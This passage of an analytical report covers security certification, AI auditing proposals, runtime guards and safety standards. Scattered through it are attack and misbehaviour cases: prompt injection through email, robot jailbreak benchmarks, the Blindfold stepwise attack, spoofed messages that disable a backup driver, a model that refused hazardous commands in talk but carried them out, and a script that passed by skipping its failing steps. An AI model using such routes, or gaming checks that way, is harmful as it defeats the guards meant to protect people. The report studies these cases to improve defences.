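4. A national body, usually a government agency, reviews the laboratory's report. In the US this is the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the National Security Agency runs.
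5. If the product passes, the national body issues a certificate and publishes the security target with a summary of the results. The laboratory's full report stays confidential.

Evaluations often take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The certificate covers one version of the product, in one configuration, and only the claims in its security target. If the security target includes the assumption that a separate company directory will check passwords, the evaluators don't examine those checks. Windows 2000 received a certificate in 2002 on the assumption that its users were not hostile and would make only casual or accidental attempts to get around its security, which did not hold on the internet.

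### What the seven levels add

Under the traditional scheme, the vendor also chooses an evaluation assurance level from 1 to 7. Each level keeps the requirements of the one below and adds more:

| Level | Official name | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | functionally tested | The laboratory tests the product against a description of its functions and searches public sources for known flaws |
| 2 | structurally tested | The vendor supplies a basic design and its own test results, and the laboratory tries simple attacks |
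| 3 | methodically tested and checked | The vendor tests more thoroughly and shows how it protects its development sites |
| 4 | methodically designed, tested and reviewed | The vendor supplies a detailed design, and the laboratory reads a sample of the source code |
| 5 | semiformally designed and tested | The vendor writes the design in a structured notation, and the product must resist moderately capable attackers |
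| 6 | semiformally verified design and tested | The vendor supplies a mathematical model of the security policy, and the product must resist highly capable attackers |
| 7 | formally verified design and tested | The vendor proves that the high-level design matches a formal specification |

Formal methods appear only at the top levels, so most certified products have no formal proof. Even at level 7, the proof can cover only the design, whereas the seL4 proof also covers the C code. Vendors rarely attempt level 7, and when they do, it is mostly for simple devices such as data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction. Smartcards make up about a third of all certificates, and *Chain of trust* (2024) reports that 97% of smartcard certificates are at level 4 or higher.

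A product's level describes how thoroughly it was examined. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* argues that if two products have the same security features, the one with the higher level is more secure. This is plausible on average, but vendors write their own security targets, so two level 4 products may have hardly any examined features in common.

Partly for this reason, the US scheme no longer uses the levels. Instead, NIAP publishes a protection profile, a standard list of requirements, for each type of product, and every product of that type has to match it exactly. Buyers lose the grade but can compare products. Since 2014, the international arrangement has also limited automatic recognition mostly to such shared profiles and to levels 1 and 2.

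### ROCA and the record of certified products

In 2017 researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic announced a flaw called ROCA in chips made by Infineon. Many of the chips had certificates at level 5 or above, and the flawed software had been in use since at least 2012.

An RSA key needs two large secret primes, which a chip normally finds by trying random numbers. To save time, Infineon's software built them from a formula. In a small version of the problem, dividing a prime larger than 7 by 210 (2 × 3 × 5 × 7) can leave any of 48 remainders, but the formula allowed only the 12 that powers of 65,537 leave. The product of two such primes also leaves one of those 12, and that product is part of the public key. Anyone could therefore recognise an affected key without knowing its secret primes.

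The real software used the product of many more primes instead of 210, which removed much more of the randomness. In a 512-bit key, each secret prime was 256 bits long but had only about 99 bits of randomness. The researchers estimated that an attacker could factor an affected 2,048-bit key for $20,000 to $40,000 of rented computing. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards.

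The chips did produce primes, so testing for that would not have revealed the flaw. The researchers blamed the secrecy around the design, which experts had examined under contract but nobody else could. By contrast, outsiders broke SIKE by working from its public description.

Besides ROCA, *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) lists two other flaws, Minerva and TPM-Fail, that exposed private keys in products certified at high levels. Patel describes a certified device for entering card PINs that researchers defeated by pushing a paperclip through a small hole in the case.

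These examples cannot show whether certified products have fewer flaws than they would have had without certification. Janovsky and colleagues used machine learning to match certificates with the US government's vulnerability database, and found that products meeting certain security requirements had fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. This is some evidence that parts of the process help, but vendors who accept demanding requirements may be more careful anyway, and the database contains only flaws that somebody found and disclosed. A smartcard may have fewer recorded flaws than a web server because it is harder to take apart and fewer people have examined it.

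Defenders of certification can reply that critics expect too much of it. Patel stresses that certification does not mean a product is free of vulnerabilities, and that it does not cover the product's next version. Laboratories also catch mistakes before products reach customers. For example, a security target may list twelve encryption options when the device offers only nine, or a device may accept a digital certificate that it should reject. These findings mostly stay in confidential reports, while failures like ROCA become famous, so the public record probably makes certification look worse than it is.

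This is a fair defence of the laboratories, but it places a heavy burden on buyers, who rarely check what the boundary leaves out. The defence is also weaker for ROCA, because generating keys was one of the chips' main functions.

### Certifying modules and organisations

FIPS 140 is a narrower scheme that the US and Canadian governments use for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that does the encryption inside a larger product. Laboratories check each algorithm against known answers and examine how the module handles its keys. The scheme's four levels mostly grade the module's own protections. At level 2 a hardware module must show signs if someone has tampered with it, and at level 3 it must react, for instance by erasing its keys when someone opens the case. A buyer can therefore learn something about the product from a higher level, as well as about the examination.

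The scheme is strict about details. Patel reports that evaluations stall when an algorithm's validation covers a different key size or processor, or an earlier version of the code. The processor matters, since one of the bugs in the libcrux dispute appeared only on machines without a certain instruction. But this strictness also discourages repairs, because fixing a security flaw changes the module, and customers may then have to choose between the repaired version and the validated one.

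Two other common schemes are for organisations. ISO/IEC 27001 is a standard for managing information security, which requires an organisation to identify its risks, choose measures against them, assign responsibility and correct problems. An outside body issues a certificate for three years and checks the organisation again every year. SOC 2 is an American report in which an accounting firm gives an opinion on a company's controls, such as how it removes access from employees who leave. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, and a type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Neither scheme shows that a particular product is secure, although a company that can't manage its own passwords securely is unlikely to make secure products.

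ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the approach of ISO 27001 to AI. A company must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, give named staff responsibility for them, and monitor the systems after release. It can then obtain a three-year certificate, as Anthropic did in January 2025. The certificate is good evidence that somebody is responsible for finding out about errors, but very weak evidence of how many there are, because the standard sets no maximum error rate. The makers of the best and worst bleed detectors in the Stockholm study could both hold the certificate, even though the worst detector missed far more bleeds.

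Some newer schemes combine both kinds of examination. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an offering from the American accountants' association and the AI Underwriting Company that pairs a SOC 2 report with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents. It includes quarterly technical tests.

### Four levels for auditing AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for graded AI audits. It covers companies that develop frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Several of its authors work for organisations that test or certify AI and could gain from more auditing.

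They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Duration | Access | Main methods | Ready (forecast of January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | weeks to a few months | several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | tests for dangerous abilities, some red-teaming, interviews with key staff | already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | at least several months | some model internals, samples of training logs, safety cases, records of decisions and incidents | repeating some of the company's tests, extensive red-teaming, checking that the audited model is the one in use | early to mid-2026 |
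| AAL-3, high | several years | all models and training data, relevant internal messages, any process or decision | continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as the company makes them | perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | continuous | everything, including computing hardware, for several independent teams | tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections, taking sample chips apart, rewards for whistleblowers | perhaps late 2027 |

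The forecasts for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed that large investments would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues guess that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, comparable to the cost of a Common Criteria evaluation. AAL-2 might cost $1 million or more, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 might cost several million dollars a year. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

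The levels differ mainly in how much auditors have to trust the company. At AAL-1, auditors mostly take its statements at face value. At AAL-2, they gather their own evidence but assume that the parts they sample are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them. AAL-3 should catch most concealment, though an elaborate fraud that compromised the monitoring could still succeed. AAL-4 is for cases where the company, or the country behind it, has strong reasons to cheat, as under a treaty between the US and China. The levels thus treat the audited company as the possible attacker, whereas Common Criteria laboratories worry mainly about what outsiders could do to the product.

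### Depth of audit and rate of failure

An AAL indicates how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions, not how rarely a system fails. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A company with an excellent system might allow only an AAL-1 audit.

Bloomfield and Rushby ask for both a failure probability and the assessors' confidence in it. An AAL resembles only the confidence, and does not quantify it. A longer audit is more likely to uncover rare failures, but a hospital that knew only the audit's level could not tell whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in a thousand answers or once in a million.

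The sample conclusions that Brundage and colleagues give for each level also concern different things. For AAL-1, the auditor finds no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. For AAL-3, the auditor confirms that the company has not done any large training runs in secret. A hospital could not use either conclusion to estimate how often the system gives bad medical advice. The levels still have a use, because a measured failure rate is of little value if the company showed the auditor a different model from the one it sells. But buyers who saw "AAL-3" on a product label could easily think the product was safer than one marked "AAL-1".

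### Configuration drift and unsafe combinations

A model's behaviour can change while its weights stay the same. Companies adjust the hidden instructions, the filters, the tools the model can use, the websites it can search, the information stored about each user, and which of several models answers a question. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for the resulting problem, which is that the audit result no longer describes the system in use. Ten such settings, each either on or off, allow 1,024 possible versions of the product. An audit of one version may be of little use in judging another that has a weaker filter and can send email.

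Common Criteria certificates have the same weakness, because they cover only the configuration that the laboratory examined. But a firewall's owner usually decides when to change its settings or install an update, whereas an AI company can change its service on its own computers without customers noticing. Brundage and colleagues warn that audit conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

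Components that are safe alone can also be unsafe together. Suppose one AI agent summarises a manager's email and another pays invoices when the manager asks. An auditor might find both acceptable. But if someone connects them, an instruction hidden in an email could reach the payment agent as an apparent request from the manager. Testing each agent alone would not reveal this. Conversely, strong controls may make a model with dangerous abilities fairly safe to use.

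Smartcard makers face a simpler version of the problem. A bank card may combine a certified chip with a certified operating system from another company, and its own certificate depends on both. According to *Chain of trust*, German and Dutch authorities require a fresh evaluation of the oldest certificate in such a chain every 18 months. Janovsky and colleagues found that unclear links between certificates make it hard to tell which products a flaw like ROCA affects. AI products may combine parts that change every few weeks, so an 18-month rule would be too slow for them.

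Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company. An audit of only its best-known chatbot might miss an internal model with fewer safeguards and more permissions. Securing the company's website also does little to prevent misuse if thieves can copy the model's weights from a training server and run the model without filters.

### The White House Accord

In September 2026 outside auditing became official, though voluntary, US policy. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, on 29 September. The two-page document asks for four layers of protection:

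- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
- An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator who also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

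The accord creates no legal duties, and President Trump described it as morally binding. It originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the White House announced dates it had agreed with the six companies, which it listed as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have its board committee meet. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted on 6 December that the auditors still had no deadline for finishing.

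The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before they need to have standards for the auditors to check. They will also write the standards themselves, much as vendors write their own security targets. The Common Criteria limits vendors' freedom through shared protection profiles and a national body that reviews the laboratory's work. The accord has neither, and it doesn't specify how thorough the audit must be, so either three weeks of tests or several years of monitoring could satisfy it.

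Even the auditor's task is a little unclear. The accord calls for an assessment of whether the company's controls work. The December statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes companies hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety", which sounds broader and more continuous.

### An early test of deeper access

Anthropic began working with outside evaluators before these dates were set. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, would have access similar to an employee's. This is much more access than an AAL-1 audit provides.

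On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An evaluator that publicly disagrees with the company it is examining shows at least some independence.

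The other result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the limits of the arrangement. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR had secured the right to disclose the removal and explain which conclusions depended on the missing evidence. Readers therefore know how much they have to take on trust, but they cannot check what was removed.

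Common Criteria laboratories also keep their full reports confidential, but a national body reads them. Brundage and colleagues want an oversight body to receive unredacted reports at AAL-3. This seems worth requiring at lower levels too, for any audit whose main evidence is secret, because otherwise the public has to rely on the reputation of a single evaluator.

### Who pays and who checks the auditors

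Under the Common Criteria, the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory that evaluates its product. Economists warn that this can create a market for lemons. If buyers cannot tell a careful examination from a superficial one, vendors have little reason to pay for care, and careful laboratories lose business. An auditor makes the same argument about the accord in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) and calls for rules that stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones.

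Desai objects that the accord does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then give a favourable opinion of them. Desai proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships and independent review of the auditors' work. The proposals are sensible, but Desai's firm, Schellman, sells AI assurance and issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so it could benefit from rules that favour established auditors.

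The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution control. In 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues published the results of a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories then polluted less.

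The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much the payment alone mattered. A pollution measurement is also easier to repeat than an AI audit, because a second audit team would need the same confidential access. Still, the result strongly suggests that auditors' honesty depends on who hires them and whether anyone checks their work. The companies in the accord could copy much of the Gujarat system by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors.

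Brundage and colleagues move in this direction only gradually as the levels rise. They want auditors to disclose financial ties at every level, and at AAL-2 they add waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. The audited company can pay for the audit until AAL-3, where the money must come from someone else. They also recommend a body like the one that has supervised American financial auditors since the Enron scandal, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

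Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a different approach, a standards body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American brokers and is funded by them. Such a body could start quickly and attract experts, but it would depend on the companies it tests unless a government agency supervised it closely.

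Government supervision has its own problems. In November the Associated Press reported that officials at the US government's AI testing centre, which is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes attacks on some non-profit evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophes caused by AI. An auditor that takes no money from AI companies can still have strong views about them, which is a reason to use several auditors with different backgrounds.

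There may not be enough evaluators to certify AI systems. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so its independence would need particular scrutiny.

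### Box-ticking and certificates that outlive the model

Auditors may also follow a checklist and miss what matters. Brundage and colleagues would let them choose their own measures and pursue problems as they appear, which makes box-ticking less likely but results harder to compare. NIAP did the opposite when it replaced levels with exact requirements. AI auditors could use a common list for things that are easy to specify, such as who can copy the weights or whether a monitoring system covers every internal agent, and rely on their own judgment when searching for dangerous behaviour.

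Even good evaluation methods may go out of date. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. METR's review of the July models appeared almost four months after the date it covered, although on the same day METR also published its assessment of the situation in October.

Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit list the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and that the conclusions lapse automatically when those conditions change. Once or twice a year, auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as who can approve a release. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and software would monitor continuously for smaller changes.

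Companies could start now by publishing an identifier for the exact model and settings the auditor examined, so that customers could see when the product no longer matched it. Deciding which changes matter is harder. If every new filter cancelled the certificate, the product would rarely have a valid one. Common Criteria schemes let vendors keep a certificate after a minor change if they can show the change does not affect security. That is much harder to show for a retrained model, so the auditor would usually have to repeat the tests to find out whether the change was minor.

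## Can a safe system be built around a component that cannot be proved safe?

Even if nobody can show by proof or testing that an AI model is safe enough, engineers may be able to stop its mistakes from causing harm. They can add a guard, a simpler and better understood component that checks or limits what the model does while it runs. Railways applied this idea before computers existed, using mechanical interlocks that prevented a signalman from sending two trains onto the same track.

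### Trusting the AI less, or making it more trustworthy

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) contrast "safe use of AI" with "safe AI". In the first, the dependability perspective, engineers trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts that they can assure by ordinary means. In the second, the trustworthiness perspective, developers try to assure the AI itself through training, testing and study of its inner workings.

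Bloomfield and Rushby favour the dependability perspective. Engineers can understand a small guard almost completely, so they have confidence in it before testing that they lack in a neural network. If the guard does not depend on how the model works, much of the evidence for it also survives a model update. A model's good behaviour in one setting also may not carry over to another. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI-written programs for robots and other machines, describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot arm. The model declined all 15 hazardous instructions when asked beforehand whether it would carry them out, but it refused none when it was moving the arm and completed the harm in four cases.

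The best argument for the trustworthiness perspective is that a guard stops only the harms its designers thought of and could measure. The model's quality also matters, even with a guard in place. Li and colleagues describe LEASH, a set of checks on a robot's tasks and actions. On 92 simulated tasks, it cut the rate of harm from 11.2% to zero for GPT-6 Astra and from 61.2% to 12.7% for GPT-6 Luna.

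Bloomfield and Rushby call the alignment of opaque AI systems "an intractable problem". That overstates the evidence, since developers have made models measurably harder to misuse. But nobody can yet use such improvements to derive a credible failure probability for a critical system, whereas it is sometimes possible to derive one by using a guard.

### How a guard works

Engineers design a guard by defining a safe region in terms of a few quantities they can measure. The guard monitors those quantities and overrides the main system when they come close to the edge of that region.

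A nuclear reactor's protection system works this way, separately from the controls that run the plant day to day. Suppose the fuel could overheat above 118% of full power. Engineers might set the protection system to act at 109%, because sensors are slightly inaccurate and a shutdown takes a few seconds. Four sensors measure the power, and the system shuts down the reactor if any two read above 109%, so a single sensor stuck on a high or low reading can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one. To shut down the reactor, the system cuts the current to the magnets that hold up the control rods, and the rods fall into the core and stop the chain reaction. The rods also fall if the electricity fails, because the magnets lose their current.

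An AI could run such a plant without the protection system needing any information about how the AI chose its settings. The protection system only compares four numbers with a limit, so its specification is short enough for engineers to check completely.

A guard also needs a safe fallback. A reactor can shut down, although its fuel still needs cooling afterwards. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its guard might hand control to a simpler autopilot. Stopping can be dangerous even for a car, as when a Waymo stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge.

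Reactors also have a containment building in case both the controls and the protection system fail. Engineers call this layering defence in depth, and Bloomfield and Rushby recommend it for AI so that no single failure can cause an accident. But extra layers make a system more complicated, and a layer that acts at the wrong time can itself cause an accident. MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX behaved rather like a badly designed guard, because it acted on one sensor's reading without checking it against the aircraft's second sensor.

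### Checking a robot's commands

Engineers can write a robot's safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always, never or eventually happen. One rule might be "never enter the loading bay while the forklift is moving". Before the robot carries out a command, a program works out what the command would do and rejects it if that would break a rule.

The simplest rules work very well. DroneServer, one of the systems that Li and colleagues survey, keeps drones inside a permitted zone. Its developers ran 110 simulated trials designed to make an AI model fly a drone out. The model declined 48 of the commands, the server blocked the other 62, and no drone left the zone. Blocking all 62 shows only that the server misses fewer than about 5% of such commands. Most of the confidence in the server has to come from inspecting its rule, which is easy because the rule compares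 a position with a boundary.

RoboGuard handles more general rules. A trusted language model translates them into temporal logic for the robot's current surroundings, and a conventional program then changes the robot's plan to comply with them. When attackers had jailbroken the robot's planner, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from over 92% to below 3%. It did worse on a different benchmark, RoboJailBench, where one kind of attack succeeded 31% of the time, down from 81%, and another succeeded 94% of the time.

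The logic can be correct even when the rule or the robot's information is wrong. In a test called Planetarium, an older model, GPT-4o, translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. A planner could solve 94.4% of the results, but only 24.8% matched the original description. Newer models probably translate better, but a planner still cannot detect this kind of mistake. Li and colleagues conclude that small, stable requirements such as speed limits and boundaries are the easiest to enforce.

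Guards can also intervene too often. In one simulated study of robots, unnecessary resets did more harm than the monitor prevented once false alarms exceeded 2–3%, even if the monitor caught every failure instantly. A real monitor with a false-alarm rate of 7.25% did worse than no monitor. People will tolerate more false alarms where a missed failure could kill, but they may also start to ignore the guard or switch it off.

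### How much safety a guard adds

Suppose a model makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is any occasion on which it has to act. A guard misses one in 10,000 of those errors. The system fails only if the model errs and the guard misses the error, so the probability of failure per demand is

10^-3 × 10^-4 = 10^-7.

This is a great improvement, and neither component has to be nearly that reliable alone. But with one demand an hour, the system's failure rate would still be a hundred times the aviation target of 10^-9 per hour.

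The calculation requires the guard's miss rate on the occasions when the model errs, which may be much higher than its miss rate in other tests. Suppose the model and the guard read the same distance sensor, and one in 100 of the model's dangerous errors happens because that sensor has frozen. The guard gets the same frozen reading and misses all of these errors. Its miss rate is then about one in 100, and the result is

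10^-3 × 10^-2 = 10^-5,

a hundred times worse. Nothing in the guard's code has changed, and it would still pass any test with a working sensor.

To show directly that the right miss rate is below one in 10,000, engineers would need to see the guard catch about 30,000 dangerous errors without a miss. This model would take 30 million demands to make that many. The engineers could create errors artificially, but then they would have to think of cases like the frozen sensor themselves.

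Versions of a program can run for a long time without failing together even if their failures are not independent. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991), an earlier version of their NASA paper, gives an example in which each version fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two given versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, testers could run them for a hundred years and probably never see a joint failure. Testers who took this as evidence of independence would underestimate the rate of joint failures by a factor of about a thousand.

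Butler and Finelli accept that hardware components wear out more or less independently if they have separate power supplies, electrical isolation and shielding. They do not accept that design errors, which come from human reasoning, are independent.

### Programs that fail together

Software engineers once hoped to make failures independent by having separate teams write versions of the same program and letting the versions vote on the output. Knight and Leveson tested this in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. On a million test inputs, the programs failed on average seven times in 10,000. But two or more failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

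AI coding agents have the same problem. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 AI-written programs in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures had been independent.

Most of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. The task required finding the smallest circle that contains three points, but these programs used the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. Programs from different companies' models made this mistake in all three languages.

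Voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program that accounted for more than half of all failures. Sixty-eight percent of the groups never failed. The rest averaged about 416 failures each, close to the maximum of 419, because two of their members usually shared the same fault and outvoted the third.

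Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern on 224 programming problems. Combining five programs raised the average share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, that proportion was below 30%. Using different models therefore helps but does not make failures independent.

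A guard has a simpler job than the model it checks, so the two should share fewer mistakes than two programs written for the same task would. The experiments show only that having different authors does not guarantee that programs fail independently. Engineers also have to look for everything the model and the guard share, such as sensors, clocks, power supplies, training data and assumptions about the world.

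Rushby and the reliability researcher Bev Littlewood proposed a way to rely less on independence. Engineers estimate the probability that the guard has any fault, instead of how often it fails, since a guard without faults cannot share one with the model. If engineers are 99.9% confident that the guard has no faults, the probability of failure in the example is at most 10^-3 × 10^-3 = 10^-6, even if a faulty guard would miss every error. Engineers can justify such confidence only for a very simple guard. The argument is also limited to the guard's design. A perfect program will still fail if its sensor has frozen, so the guard needs its own sensors.

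An attacker can deliberately look for shared weaknesses. Li and colleagues describe a simulated contest in which AI agents wrote programs to attack and defend a self-driving vehicle. The defenders added a backup driver that took over in an emergency, and the vehicle then reached its goal in all five matches. In the next round, an attacker sent messages on the channel the backup driver was watching, the backup driver stood down, and the vehicle crashed.

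### When the guard also needs AI

A reactor's guard can measure power directly, but a car's guard has to locate pedestrians. Radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) can detect that something is ahead without AI, but telling a child from a drifting plastic bag usually requires a learned system. A guard that braked hard for both would cause rear-end collisions. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such a guard may need AI, and recommend making it different from the AI it checks.

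Two different systems can still fail together if the same situations are difficult for both. Suppose two pedestrian detectors work perfectly except in heavy rain at night, which accounts for 1% of encounters. In those conditions each misses one pedestrian in ten, so each misses one in 1,000 overall. If their failures were independent across all encounters, both would miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. But in the rain, even though neither detector affects the other, both miss one pedestrian in 100, which is one in 10,000 overall. That is a hundred times the rate for independent failures.

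Using different kinds of sensor helps if they struggle in different conditions. A thermal camera works well in the dark but has more trouble on hot days, when people are about as warm as the street. If the second detector used one and missed pedestrians mainly on hot afternoons, the two detectors would rarely fail together. But heavy rain can degrade several kinds of sensor at once. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) recommends causal models of the system and its environment, which would help engineers judge whether their safety requirements are complete. Such a model could show that rain affects two sensors that otherwise seem unrelated.

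Engineers can also narrow the operating conditions. If the car in the example never drove in heavy rain at night, neither detector would miss anyone. A slow shuttle on a fixed route is even easier to make safe, because its makers can study every crossing and it can stop within a few metres. But the car must recognise when it is about to leave its permitted conditions. A clock and a rain sensor can detect a wet night, but the same AI that needs guarding may mistake a closed construction area for an open road. Waymo's cars drove into such an area in November 2026.

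The third approach is to ask the AI for outputs that are easy to check. Planning a route through traffic is difficult, but checking that the car can stop in time takes one line of arithmetic. A car travelling at speed v, with a reaction time t and braking at a rate a, needs a distance of

vt + v²/(2a).

A car travelling at 15 metres per second needs about 26 metres to stop if it takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. A guard can reject any plan that brings the car closer than that to a stationary obstacle at that speed, however the AI produced the plan. Guaranteed Safe AI relies on the same idea.

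The stopping check still depends on someone or something finding the obstacle first. If a detector reports a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, radar can check that spot. But if the detector misses a pedestrian, which is more dangerous than reporting one who isn't there, radar has no particular spot to check.

Laboratories have an easier version of the problem, because they can rehearse an experiment before running it. Li and colleagues describe a system for trapped-ion experiments in which an AI's command needs a digital token to reach the equipment. The system issues the token only after the script has stayed within each device's limits in a simulator or a person has approved it. The token is valid only for that exact command, so the AI cannot change the command afterwards. But a simulator can accept a useless script. In another laboratory project, an AI-written script for a liquid-handling robot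 ran without errors only because it avoided the steps that caused them, and so it did not carry out the experiment.

### Advice without a safe region

Guards help least with open-ended advice. Bloomfield and Rushby note that for tasks such as research and correspondence, people often cannot specify a correct answer and can only say "I know it when I see it". A medical chatbot has no fixed limit like 109% power, because the safety of its advice depends on the patient as well as the words.

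Refusing to answer is not reliably safe either, because doing nothing would have been a severe error in many of the medical cases that Wu and colleagues tested.

Some parts of the advice do have limits that a program can check. A guard could stop a chatbot from recommending more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day to an adult, but would not stop it from telling someone with diabetic ketoacidosis to stay at home.

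Developers can use another model to judge the whole answer, but then they must assure that model too. Judging can be hard even when the outcome is visible. Li and colleagues report that the best of 13 vision-language models tested on robot tasks averaged 77% accuracy across successful and failed attempts. If a guard missed 23% of the dangerous errors in the earlier example, the failure rate would fall only from 10^-3 to 2.3 × 10^-4. A doctor who reviews the advice may do much better, but could also be swayed by a confident answer.

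Sometimes a model's output is dangerous because it is correct, as with instructions for making a biological weapon. An attacker can also get past filters by asking for a series of steps that each look harmless but are harmful together, as in Blindfold, an attack on robots.

For advice of this kind, much of the protection has to come from the model itself, so developers have to take the trustworthiness perspective. Guards are more useful when an AI agent acts on its own conclusions. A bank may be unable to check an agent's reasoning about an invoice, but it can still refuse any payment above a fixed amount.

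## What do standards for safety-critical AI ask for, and what should they?

Regulators already have to decide which learned systems may fly, drive, treat patients or help run a power grid. None of the main standards for these uses requires a formal proof that the learned component is correct. Each accepts other kinds of evidence, which differ considerably between sectors.

### Aircraft: from tracing code to tracing data

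Aviation authorities normally judge airborne software by DO-178C, a standard from 2011. It grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure would not affect safety. Developers must meet a list of objectives, 71 of them at level A, and keep records showing that they did. The standard sets no failure rate for software.

Many of the objectives concern tracing. Engineers must be able to trace each requirement through more detailed requirements to the lines of code that implement it, and to the tests that check them. They must also be able to trace any line back to the requirement that justifies it, because a line without one may be part of a function nobody asked for.

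Engineers learn very little about a neural network by tracing it to requirements. Each of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks has about 13,000 weights, but the code that runs it is a short loop of multiplications and additions. Engineers can easily trace the loop to a requirement but not the weights, because no requirement explains why a particular weight is 0.3 rather than 0.4, and changing that weight would slightly alter the scores in many situations.

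DO-178C's test coverage measure has the same problem. At level A, tests must run every statement and show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. This exposes forgotten branches in ordinary software, but almost any input to a neural network runs all of its code, so a handful of tests could achieve full coverage and reveal hardly anything about what the network has learned.

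The engineering society SAE and the European standards body EUROCAE set up a joint committee on the problem in 2019. Its gap analysis, SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, examines why engineers cannot reliably use existing standards for AI. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, wants evidence that a learned system works safely within a declared operational domain, along with controls on how developers collect, select and label data. EASA calls the core of its approach learning assurance. For a camera system that finds runways, it would go roughly like this:

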